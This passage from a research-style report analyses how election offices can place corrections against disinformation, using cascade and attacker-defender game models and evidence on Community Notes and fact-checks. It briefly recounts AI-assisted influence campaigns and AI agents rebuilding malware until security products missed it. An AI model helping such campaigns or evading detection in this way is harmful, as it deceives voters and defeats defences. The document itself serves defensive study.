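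*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tests a method that combines a detector of AI-written messages with patterns across users, topics and time. The method recovered clear campaigns that Grimme had constructed himself. He then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody has a full list of the campaigns in that election, so these findings have no comparable error rate.

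Even the labels in real data depend on earlier detection. For the 2019 British election, Di Marco and colleagues used labels that count users as coordinated if they are connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. Such a cut-off always labels someone, even if there is no campaign. The researchers say the labels show coordination, not deception. For state-backed campaigns, they relied on accounts that the platform had identified and removed, which leaves out any it missed.

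Coordination detectors also need time to gather evidence. The Telegram tests scored channels over two weeks, but half of all forwards happened within about two hours of the original post, and a tenth within about two minutes. A detector that needs two weeks of posts cannot supply the rival seed set for a story that began spreading this morning. It could help with later stories by raising s(v) for the accounts it flags and showing which of them act together.

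### How late corrections arrive

Community Notes on X provides the best record of delays. A note appears publicly only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median time from a post to its first helpful note at 15.3 hours, and the mean at 65.7 hours because some notes arrive days later. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), cites another study's similar average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. It also cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time half of a post's spread is over.

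The wait for a note and the wait for a verdict on it each make up roughly half of the delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. In *Better with Experience* (2026), health notes appeared sooner, after 6.1 to 7.1 hours depending on the type of post, but the verdict still took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours.

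X has let outside AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of helpful notes per day has since risen by 86%. The AI writers work from lists of posts that readers have questioned. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it entered the broadest list, though a tenth of posts entered it within nine minutes of being published. On the most selective list, which requires more requests from readers, the median age was ten hours.

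However quickly a note is written, it must still wait for about ten ratings before it can appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which AI-written notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be rated helpful, compared with 5.9 hours for human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Wack and Warren found that displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post.

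These medians include only the notes that succeeded. *Beyond the Crowd* found that 87.9% of health notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample, 7% of the posts that Grok judged false displayed a note, so most false posts never receive this kind of correction.

An election office can ask people to post a correction without waiting for raters, but it still has to notice the story, check it, find out where it is spreading and persuade k accounts to help. These studies do not measure how long the persuading takes. The comparison with the model also depends on how long a step lasts. A 15-hour delay is between seven and eight steps if a step is the two hours that a typical Telegram forward takes, or 270 steps if it is the 200 seconds that Simpson and colleagues assumed. Either delay would be too long in the running example, where every seed is worthless by step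 3.

The office may therefore do better to act on a guess than to wait for proof. Suppose R and H are equally likely to be the source. If the office acts at once, it would seed A and save 0.625 accounts on average. If one step of investigation reveals the source with certainty, the office can still seed A or one of H's followers in time, and the average rises to 0.875. If the investigation takes two steps, the average falls to at most 0.19, even if the office can also see whether A and B have adopted the story. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if it takes one step but not if it takes two, whether a step lasts two hours or 200 seconds.

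## Planning for a rival who reacts

In the previous section, the rival's starting accounts were hard to find but fixed. A campaign that can see the correction can start again from another account. Suppose the election office correctly traces the false story to R and seeds a correction at account A. If the rival also controls the hub H, it can respond by posting the story there, which changes the rival seed set. This second wave reaches 2.5 accounts on average, and the seed at A protects none of them.

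A corrector may face any of three situations:

- The rival is fixed, so its starting accounts don't depend on what the corrector does. Every method described so far assumes this, including those that give each account a probability of being a starting account.
- The rival knows the corrector's rule and chooses its starting accounts accordingly. It may have noticed, for example, that corrections always go to the accounts with the most followers.
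- The rival keeps adapting. It watches where each correction appears and moves again, perhaps many times before election day.

Some rivals can do more than switch accounts. Facebook suspended government-related accounts during Uganda's 2021 election, and the authorities then blocked Facebook (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*).

### Two audiences, one correction

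Suppose a rival can aim one false story at either of two separate groups of voters, X and Y. (Earlier examples used single accounts.) Without a correction, the story misleads 100 people in X or 60 in Y. The election office can protect one group, and its protection always works.

If the office always protects X, where more people are at risk, a rival who knows this will attack Y and mislead 60 people. Always protecting Y is worse, because the rival will then mislead 100 people in X.

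Now let the office protect X with probability p and Y the rest of the time. An attack on X misleads 100 × (1 − p) people on average, and an attack on Y misleads 60 × p. The rival will choose whichever is larger, so the office does best by making them equal:

**100 × (1 − p) = 60 × p, which gives p = 0.625.**

Either attack now misleads 37.5 people on average, instead of 60. Even if the office published the figure of 0.625, the rival couldn't do better. The rival's best rule is to attack X with probability 0.375 and Y with probability 0.625. It attacks the smaller audience more often because the office guards the larger one more heavily.

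Against a rival who responds to the corrector's rule, the best placement may therefore be a random rule rather than a fixed list of seeds. How much randomising helps depends on how well corrections work. If a correction prevents only half the harm in the audience it protects, the office does best by protecting X with probability 0.875. It then loses an average of 56.25 people, only slightly fewer than the 60 lost by always protecting X. If a correction prevents 40% of the harm or less, the office should protect X every time.

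The random rule also helps only if the rival commits before it sees which audience the office has protected. If the rival can wait, it attacks Y whenever the office protects X, and X whenever the office protects Y. The rival then misleads 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 100 = 75 people on average, compared with 60 if the office always protects X. This is a serious limitation, because corrections are usually public posts. Randomising suits preparations that the rival can't observe, such as deciding which communities' posts the office will monitor on a given day.

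The office can also gain by waiting to see the attack, and if it can still respond in time, it loses nobody in this game. Keeping the detection delay short therefore matters even more against a rival who reacts than against one whose plan is fixed.

### Defending an election across many channels

*Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2018) analyses a larger game of this kind. An attacker and a defender compete over a set of advertising channels, each reaching some of the voters. The attacker wants to switch as many votes as possible to one of two candidates, and the defender wants to prevent those switches but doesn't care who wins.

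The attacker can send a false story through at most k_a channels. The defender can protect at most k_d channels, for instance by labelling the story or sending a counter-message. For each channel u and voter v, the model has two probabilities:

- p(u, v) is the chance that the false story on channel u changes v's vote.
- q(u, v) is the chance that protecting channel u makes v immune to the story, whichever channel it comes through.

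If the defender protects the channels in a set D and the attacker uses those in a set T, the expected number of switched votes is

**f(D, T) = Σ θ(v) × miss(v) × hit(v), summed over all voters v.**

Here θ(v) is 1 if the voter starts out preferring the other candidate and 0 if not, since only voters who start out that way can switch. The chance that the defender fails to immunise the voter, miss(v), is the product of 1 − q(u, v) over the channels in D. The chance that the attack succeeds if the voter is not immunised, hit(v), is 1 minus the product of 1 − p(u, v) over the channels in T. If a voter uses two attacked channels with p = 0.2 each, hit(v) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Protecting one of those channels with q = 0.5 halves the risk to 0.18.

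The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so neither side does worse by announcing its probabilities first, as with the figure of 0.625 above. The difficulty is that there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 channels out of 100, so neither side can list them all.

The easier version of the game gives each voter only one channel, as when each channel corresponds to a demographic group. Attacking a channel then has a fixed value, and protecting it removes a fixed part of that value. Wilder and Vorobeychik solve this version by simulating many rounds of play. In each round, both sides score every channel against all of the opponent's past choices, add a random number to each score and choose the highest-scoring channels. With enough rounds, a defender who then picks at random from its own past choices gets as close to optimal as desired. In the worst case, this takes five million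 rounds for 500 voters, budgets of five channels and an allowed error of one vote.

When voters use several channels, a second channel may reach people the first already covers. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the best random rule on every network. The defender's reply to any given attacker still has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm works for that part. Wilder and Vorobeychik alternate between a greedy reply by the defender and a small adjustment to the attacker's probabilities. They prove that the resulting rule allows at most about twice as many switched votes as the best one.

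That guarantee requires a much larger budget. As with several campaigns at once, a placement that saves 63% as many voters as the best one can still leave many times the minimum number misled. Wilder and Vorobeychik therefore let the defender protect more channels than the optimal placement used for comparison. With 500 voters and an error of one vote, the defender needs about 38 channels instead of five.

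### Not knowing who can be persuaded

A defender rarely knows how each person intends to vote. Wilder and Vorobeychik consider three degrees of ignorance:

- Both sides know only the probability that each voter prefers each candidate. The same algorithms work with these probabilities in place of θ(v).
- The attacker knows the true preferences and the defender knows only the probabilities. The defender draws many possible electorates, simulates a separate attacker for each and plays against their average.
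- The defender has an estimate of every voter's preference, but up to ℓ of the estimates are wrong in the most damaging way. This is equivalent to giving the attacker ℓ extra channels, each of which always switches one voter and which the defender cannot protect.

The guarantees are as strong in all three cases as when the defender knows every preference.

The experiments used Yahoo records of advertisers bidding on search phrases. In each test, 100 phrases stood in for channels and 500 advertisers' accounts stood in for voters. Wilder and Vorobeychik chose the voters' preferences at random and drew the persuasion and protection probabilities at random between 0 and 0.2. Even without an enlarged budget, the algorithm's rule was on average within 6% of the best possible rule for every combination of budgets reported, which is much better than the guarantee.

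When the attacker used many channels, a moderate defence budget prevented many of the switches, and increasing it further added little. When the attacker used few, even a large defence budget had little effect, because the two sides seldom chose the same channels and a small attack leaves less harm to prevent.

Letting the attacker see the true preferences hardly helped it. This may be partly because the preferences were random, which leaves little difference between the channels' audiences. In a real electorate, where a candidate's supporters cluster in particular places and media, this knowledge could help the attacker more. Worst-case estimation errors did hurt the defender, and its losses grew in proportion to ℓ.

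### Letting the story spread

Voters in this game receive messages directly from channels and never pass them on, so the model leaves out the added benefit of protecting someone who would have spread disinformation to many others.

In the running example, suppose the rival controls both R and H but can start the story from only one of them, and the office has one corrective seed. The table shows the average number of accounts that adopt the story, not counting the one that starts it.

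| | Story starts at R | Story starts at H |
|---|---|---|
| Seed at A | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Seed at one of H's followers | 2.25 | 2.0 |

If the office always seeds A, the rival starts at H and misleads 2.5 accounts. If it always seeds a follower of H, the rival misleads at most 2.25. The best rule is to seed A with probability 1/7 and a follower of H with probability 6/7, which lowers the expected number of misled accounts to about 2.07.

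This is nearly the opposite of the earlier advice to seed A unless the probability that H is the source exceeds about 0.71. A rival who chooses freely will start at H with exactly that probability, 5/7, because the office can then do no better than guess.

On a large network, the office can build such a rule by starting with a short list of options for each side and solving the game limited to those. It then adds each side's best reply to the other's current rule, solves the game again, and repeats until neither reply brings an improvement. If both messages are equally likely to spread along any given link, the office's reply is an ordinary placement problem averaged over the rival's possible starts, so it has diminishing returns, as does the rival's reply. But the greedy algorithm finds only approximate replies, so the 63% guarantee for one reply doesn't carry over to the whole rule.

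Other cascade games have several defenders that don't coordinate, such as a platform, a newspaper and an election office. In *Distributed Rumor Blocking with Multiple Positive Cascades* (Tong, Wu and Du, 2017), each defender chooses its own seeds while the rumour's seeds stay fixed. The model represents private messaging, so an account contacts one neighbour per step instead of all at once.

Once no defender wants to change its seeds, at least half as many accounts stay free of the rumour as under the best joint plan. This guarantee falls to about 39% if the defenders choose seeds with an approximate method, such as a greedy algorithm. Both guarantees are weaker than they sound because they again count accounts that were never in danger. In simulations on real social networks, though, the uncoordinated defenders did about as well as a single planner using the best available algorithms.

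### Playing several rounds

If a rival keeps adapting, placement becomes a repeated game, and the rival can exploit an office that learns from experience in a predictable way. Suppose the office in the two-audience game always protects the audience where past attacks would have done more harm in total. The rival can work out the office's choice each time and attack the other audience, so every attack succeeds. Over time the rival attacks X three times for every five attacks on Y, and misleads an average of 75 people per round.

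The office can fix this by adding random numbers to the totals before comparing them, as Wilder and Vorobeychik's simulated players do. Over many rounds, its average loss will then be little more than if it had protected the best single audience every time. If a share x of the attacks hit X, the office would have lost an average of 60 × (1 − x) per round by always protecting X, and 100 × x by always protecting Y. The smaller of these is never above 37.5. The office therefore gets close to the value of the original game without calculating the rival's strategy.

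Halving the gap to the best fixed choice takes about four times as many rounds, but an election may allow only a few. After each round, the office also has to learn where the rival attacked and how much harm the attack would have done without protection.

An adaptive corrector might also hold some seeds back for later attacks. In the running example, suppose the story has started at R and the office has already seeded A. A second seed at B would save 1.0 more accounts. The same seed held for a second wave from H would save at most 0.5, so the office should use it now. Holding it back would be better only if the chance of a second wave, multiplied by the number of accounts the seed could save from it, exceeded 1.0.

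### What AI gives the rival

AI makes it easier for a rival to launch another attack. In the two-audience game, the rival could make only one. If cheap accounts and machine-written messages let it attack X and Y together, the office loses 60 people when it protects X and 100 when it protects Y. Randomising no longer helps, and the office again does best by always protecting X, the larger audience. Random rules are useful against a rival who has to choose which audience to attack, so they become less useful as attacks get easier to launch.

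A rival can also weaken a correction's protection by changing the message. A correction about polling hours doesn't protect anyone from a new story about voter identification, and an AI system can write the second story as soon as the first one fails.

Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI use in influence campaigns. The last column adds what each level would mean for a corrector.

| Level | What the campaign does | What changes for placement |
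|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate and vary messages | More stories, each needing its own correction |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Many fake accounts keep separate identities, mostly under human direction | More possible starting accounts |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigns | AI agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | The rival may move before the correction has spread |
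| Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims | The corrector no longer knows what the rival gains from each attack |

Schroeder and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They still expect the risk to grow, because the components already exist. Language models can maintain personas, remember earlier conversations and vary their timing, and small models on ordinary computers can write political messages in the voice of a given persona. A campaign can still be expensive when its messages are cheap, because someone has to supply accounts, local knowledge and credibility. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first.

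### Campaigns on record

The documented cases fit that expectation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two commercial operations that used its model Claude. One, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

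The other managed about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. It used census and electoral data to target voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators put new accounts through a warm-up period to make them look real before using them. A corrector who estimates each account's chance of starting a false story from its past behaviour would have found nothing suspicious in these new accounts' records.

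Anthropic found no sign that either operation had spread to real communities. The French network's sites also revealed their coordination by publishing nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Both operations seem to belong to the second of Schroeder and colleagues' levels, in which humans direct many personas.

Human involvement can make a campaign more effective. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a Russian operation had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published material (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, higher than any other it had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind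 "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). A separate Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under invented bylines (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, 2026). The accounts that first spread such a story include real newspapers, which a corrector might otherwise have chosen to spread the correction.

Some evidence points towards more autonomy. A Lawfare podcast discusses documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe a system for profiling people and generating durable personas, but don't show how well it works. The clearest case of automated adaptation comes from hacking. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. An influence campaign could adapt its accounts to evade moderation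 systems in much the same way.

AI companies see only the campaigns that use their own models and that they catch. An operator running a small model on its own computers wouldn't appear in their reports, so the lack of evidence for autonomous swarms is a weaker reason to doubt they exist than it looks. These cases also don't settle how much harm the campaigns do. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

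### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of sexually abusing a pupil when he was a teacher. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the 2024 election.

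The fact-checker Lead Stories responded within about a day. Its article *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) quotes the real former student, who said he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. A detection tool rated the footage more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

The video's early spread would have been hard to predict from past behaviour. Shalev (2026), in the partisan newsletter piece *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reports that someone had opened the account a month earlier under the former student's name, that fifteen bots shared the video at once, and that an account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. If that is right, the original account had almost no history, and suspending it after a day came too late to stop the story. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation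 boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the group made false claims about three Democratic Senate candidates, so a defender who protected only one race would have left the others unprotected.

The story also spread outside the follower network. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes such errors to a data void, a period when a claim is so new that little reliable information about it exists. The campaign may not have been trying to influence chatbots.

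Chatbots often do better than this. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently resisted well-known election conspiracy theories, but that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video. When a fake video makes a new accusation, chatbots may not recognise the fake and also lack published rebuttals to draw on.

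In the running example, a chatbot that repeats the story would make widely followed accounts more useful as corrective seeds. Suppose that after the story has finished spreading, every account asks a chatbot about it, and each account that holds neither message adopts the false story with probability q. A seed at A then saves 1.25 + 1.25q accounts on average, because the correction also protects people from the chatbot's answer. A seed at the hub H, which saves nobody without the chatbot, saves 3.5q.

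A is still the better choice unless q exceeds about 0.56, so a chatbot that misleads one person in ten doesn't change the placement. But neither seed protects more than a few of the people who ask. Publishing a rebuttal within hours, where the chatbot can find it, could lower q for everyone who asks.

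## Choosing what a corrective seed does

The cascade model represents only one kind of correction, in which a corrective seed adopts the truth and passes it on, and everyone who adopts it becomes immune to the false story. Studies of real corrections only partly support each of these assumptions. Other kinds of correction also change what the corrector has to choose. For example, a rebuttal that chatbots can find corrects a story without any seeds.

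### How far corrections travel

The earlier figure that true stories spread six times more slowly comes from a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. Across about 126,000 stories, users were 70% more likely to retweet false ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later compared true and false cascades of the same size in these data, most of the differences besides size disappeared. This fits the cascade model, where a higher propagation probability is enough to make false stories spread further.

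An older study of Facebook, which Adrien Friggeri and colleagues published in 2014, suggests the opposite. They tracked thousands of rumours listed by the fact-checking site Snopes and found that true ones attracted more shares per upload. When someone commented on a shared rumour with a link to Snopes, the person who had shared it became more likely to delete it, but large cascades collected hundreds of these comments and kept growing.

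Neither study measured how far corrections spread. The true stories were separate rumours that happened to be true, and a surprising true story may spread much better than a denial of somebody else's claim.

A correction can also spread widely among people who don't need it. Furutani and colleagues cite a finding by Fabiana Zollo and colleagues that people who already doubted a false story were the main readers of its correction. In the model, the correction can spread along every link that the false story could use. But if mostly sceptics pass it on, it will circulate among accounts that were never likely to adopt the story.

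*Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) describes research by Micallef and colleagues on COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter, in which ordinary users posted 96% of corrections. These corrections attracted more attention than those by professional fact-checkers.

The wording of a correction may matter too. Wack and Warren cite a four-country survey experiment in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks that confirmed true claims than with those that refuted false ones. An election office might therefore do better with "Polls are open until 8 p.m." than with "It is false that polls close at 5 p.m."

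Recent research has focused on notes attached to false posts. The placement algorithms require the probability that a separate correction will spread across each link, and these probabilities are still largely guesses.

### Whether the truth protects people who see it

Corrections reduce belief in false claims on average, according to the meta-analyses that Wack and Warren review. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) notes that the "backfire effect" researchers once worried about, in which repeated correction entrenches false beliefs, has mostly failed to replicate.

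Reducing people's belief in a false claim falls well short of making them immune to it. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry reports an experiment during the 2019 European election campaign in which French Facebook users saw false statements by a far-right party. Some users also saw fact-checks, and all users could then share the statements on their own pages. The fact-checks reduced sharing by about 45%, so more than half of it continued. The reduction was about the same when users could choose whether to view the fact-check.

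The participants saw the fact-check and the false statement in the same session. A correction read a week earlier may protect people less. Furutani and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of advance warnings can fade, and that false claims keep influencing people's reasoning even after a retraction.

Partial protection reduces the value of some seeds much more than others. In an earlier version of the fourteen-account network, the hub H had a link to account A, and a seed at H was worth 0.625 saved accounts. A seed at H can save accounts only by persuading A, so its value falls to 0.28 if the correction makes A only 45% less likely to adopt the false story. A seed at A keeps its full value of 1.25, because someone who has agreed to post the correction won't share the false story, and C, D and E could only have got it from A. When corrections persuade weakly, the corrector should favour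 accounts directly in the story's path over popular accounts further away.

The model also assumes that an account never changes its mind, which may be too pessimistic. *From Propagation to Protection* (Zahoor, Bashir and Gillani, 2026) proposes a model in which each account's awareness lies between −1 and 1. The account weighs support from friendly contacts against discouragement from hostile ones, and updates its awareness if the combined signal is strong enough. Awareness can therefore weaken or reverse. The greedy algorithm's guarantee for reducing harm is weaker in this model. The tests were simulations, so they don't show how often people reverse themselves. Deletions, which become more common after a correction, are more direct evidence that some people do, at least in public.

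### Whether the chosen accounts agree

The placement algorithms described so far assume that every chosen account does as asked. Suppose that A agrees to post the correction with probability w, H is certain to agree, and the office has time to ask only one of them. Asking A saves 1.25w accounts on average. If corrections fully protect those who adopt them, the office should ask A only if w is above 0.5. With the 45% effect, that threshold drops to 0.225.

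The office would need to estimate w separately for each account, and the accounts in the story's path may be the least willing. A, for example, follows R and may like what R posts.

Whether a correction works also depends on who delivers it. *Angry but Accurate* cites research showing that people are far more likely to accept a correction from someone they have a social tie with than from a stranger. This is a reason to choose a friend of the people at risk as a seed over a distant celebrity. The review also cites evidence that correcting someone in public can make their later sharing more partisan and toxic. A private message may sometimes be safer, although nobody else can see it or pass it on.

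Recruited accounts don't need to be experts. *Trust the crowd*, a study of claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones. Explanation also helps. Drolsbach and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that users trusted notes written for a specific post more than generic misinformation labels.

### Other ways to deliver a correction

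Asking an account to post is one option, and several others don't require the corrector to choose a position in the network.

| Form | Who sees it | What the corrector chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Post by a recruited account | Its followers, and more people if they share it | Which accounts to ask |
| Paid placement | The audience that the advertiser buys | Which audience to target |
| Reply to the false post | People who open the replies | Which posts to answer |
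| Note attached to the false post, written by a person or an AI | People who see the post once the note is on display | Which posts to annotate |
| Advance warning | People who receive it before the story | Whom to warn, and about what |
| Chatbot answer | People who ask | What to publish for the chatbot to find |

Attached notes have by far the best evidence on resharing, thanks to Community Notes, whose data are public.

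### How much notes reduce sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened to each of these posts without its note, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without a displayed note that had been spreading in the same way. Reposts were 46.1% lower than in the control after the note appeared, but only 11.6% lower over the post's whole life.

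The difference arises because notes appear late. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 suggests that only about a quarter of a post's reposts were still to come when its note appeared, though this is rough because both numbers are averages. By the same rough calculation, a note that appeared halfway through a post's spread would have cut total reposts by about 23%.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect with a different method, difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a post's spread after its note appears with the change in comparison posts over the same period. Across 237,180 fact-checked cascades, notes reduced later spread by 61.2% on average, though by less for posts from influential users.

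X's own experiment gave a smaller figure. The platform showed notes to some users and hid them from others, and those who saw the notes shared 25–34% less, as Slaughter and colleagues recount. This experiment measured individual decisions, while the other two studies measured whole cascades, in which each repost can lead to more. Suppose each repost leads directly to 0.5 more on average, and so to one more in total (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). If a note makes everyone 30% less likely to repost, 0.5 becomes 0.35 and the total falls from 1 to 0.54, a reduction of 46%. This compounding would also explain why Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts spread through fewer successive steps.

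These results apply to posts that received a note. Across the whole platform, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the programme reduced engagement with misleading tweets, and suggests that notes may come too late. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found visible notes on only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024.

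Professional fact-checks on Facebook have had a modest effect. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) recorded the stories that fact-checkers at the French news agency AFP proposed in daily meetings over 18 months, then compared similar stories that did and didn't receive a fact-check. Fact-checking reduced circulation by about 8%, and the effect came entirely from stories rated "False". Facebook also penalised fact-checked posts in its ranking, but part of the reduction may come from users' own behaviour, according to the news site Indicator.

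### What corrected authors do next

A correction can lead an author to delete a misleading post, which stops it from spreading further. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a summary of the study by Chuai and colleagues, reports that notes made deletion 94.3% more likely. A study described by the University of Rochester found a smaller increase of 32% when it compared posts that had public notes with posts whose notes only contributors could see. On Facebook, Cagé and colleagues found that a fact-check more than doubled deletions of posts about the story it covered. The cascade model leaves out this benefit because it treats every account that already holds the false story as beyond correction.

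Notes do less to discourage the next false story. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked the accounts behind 3,516 noted posts and found no meaningful loss of followers. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that accounts with the most misleading posts before their first correction posted more afterwards. Cagé and colleagues, by contrast, found that Facebook users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. Facebook's ranking penalties might explain the difference. On X, a rival who runs many accounts can have a post noted and still keep the audience for the next one.

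### Notes written by AI

AI now writes a large share of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those X displayed. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note, the AI's came first 60% of the time. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, so much of the AI's work adds to what volunteers do.

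The system also saves volunteer raters time. It filters its drafts before submitting them, and after as few as three ratings it can delete a submitted note that is likely to fail. As a result, 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. This matters because more than half of the notes without a verdict have too few ratings to get one.

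*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compared 1,614 notes by a different AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. On the left–right scale used for raters, scores above 0.15 count as right-leaning, and the fitted equation puts the AI notes' advantage at zero by about 0.55. An office trying to reach strongly right-leaning users therefore can't assume they will prefer AI notes to human ones.

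The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They did best on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources already exist. A note on a new fake video of a candidate may not yet have any source to cite.

Neither study measured whether AI-written notes reduce resharing. Slaughter and colleagues collected their data before X allowed AI to write notes, so the 46.1% figure comes from notes written by people. If readers respond to the text and its sources, AI notes should work about as well, but readers may respond differently once they know an AI wrote the note.

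Depending on a few AI systems is another risk. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, and Indicator reports that eight bots write half of the notes. A mistake that one bot repeats could affect many posts before volunteers notice the pattern. X is also trying Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

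### What a note changes about placement

An attached note goes wherever the false post goes, so the corrector doesn't need to know the network. In the running example, suppose a note attached to R's post from the start lowers the probability on every link from 0.5 to 0.35. The expected number of accounts that adopt the story then falls from 2.25 to 2 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.35² = 1.31, so the note saves 0.94 accounts. A seed at A would save 1.25, but to choose A the office must know that R is the source and that A lies between R and other accounts.

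If H posted the story instead, a note on H's post would save 0.75 accounts, while the best single seed would save 0.5. The office can request the note without knowing who follows whom.

Notes also lose value with delay, though less abruptly. A note that appears after A and B have made their decisions, but before their followers have, saves 0.375 accounts. By then, a seed at A saves none, and the best remaining seed saves 0.25.

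A note covers only the post it is attached to. If the campaign publishes the story in twenty versions, the corrector needs twenty notes, each with enough ratings. A correction that addresses the underlying claim, such as a post saying that polls close at 8 p.m., gives people who read it some protection against all twenty. AI makes rewriting easy, so it weakens notes more than it weakens this kind of correction. Screenshots and copies on other platforms cause the same problem.

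The office can use both. With a note in place from the start, a seed at A saves another 0.72 accounts, for a total of 1.66. The seed saves fewer accounts than it would without the note because the note has already made the story less likely to reach A and its followers.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking tries to make people harder to fool before they see a false story. A warning can refute an expected claim or teach people to recognise a common manipulation technique, such as impersonating an expert. Google's Jigsaw unit, whose practical guide Furutani and colleagues summarise, recommends naming the technique, keeping the message short and engaging, and delivering it at the right time. In a field experiment on YouTube, short videos placed directly before misleading or related videos made viewers better at recognising manipulation and less willing to share false content. Games in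 which people practise the techniques work better than videos or text, but people have to want to play them.

False rumours about polling hours are predictable, so an election office can warn voters about them weeks ahead. It can't refute an invented accusation against a candidate before someone makes it, though it can warn people to expect fake videos.

Furutani and colleagues turn prebunking into a placement problem. Each account v has a susceptibility q(v), the probability that the false story deceives it if the story reaches it. A warning reduces this to

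**(1 − ε(v)) × q(v),**

where ε(v) is the strength of the warning's effect on that account. The warning doesn't spread and the recipient doesn't post anything at first. If the false story later reaches the recipient, it either deceives them and they share it, or they see through it and share a correction. The corrector chooses k accounts to warn so that as few accounts as possible share the false story.

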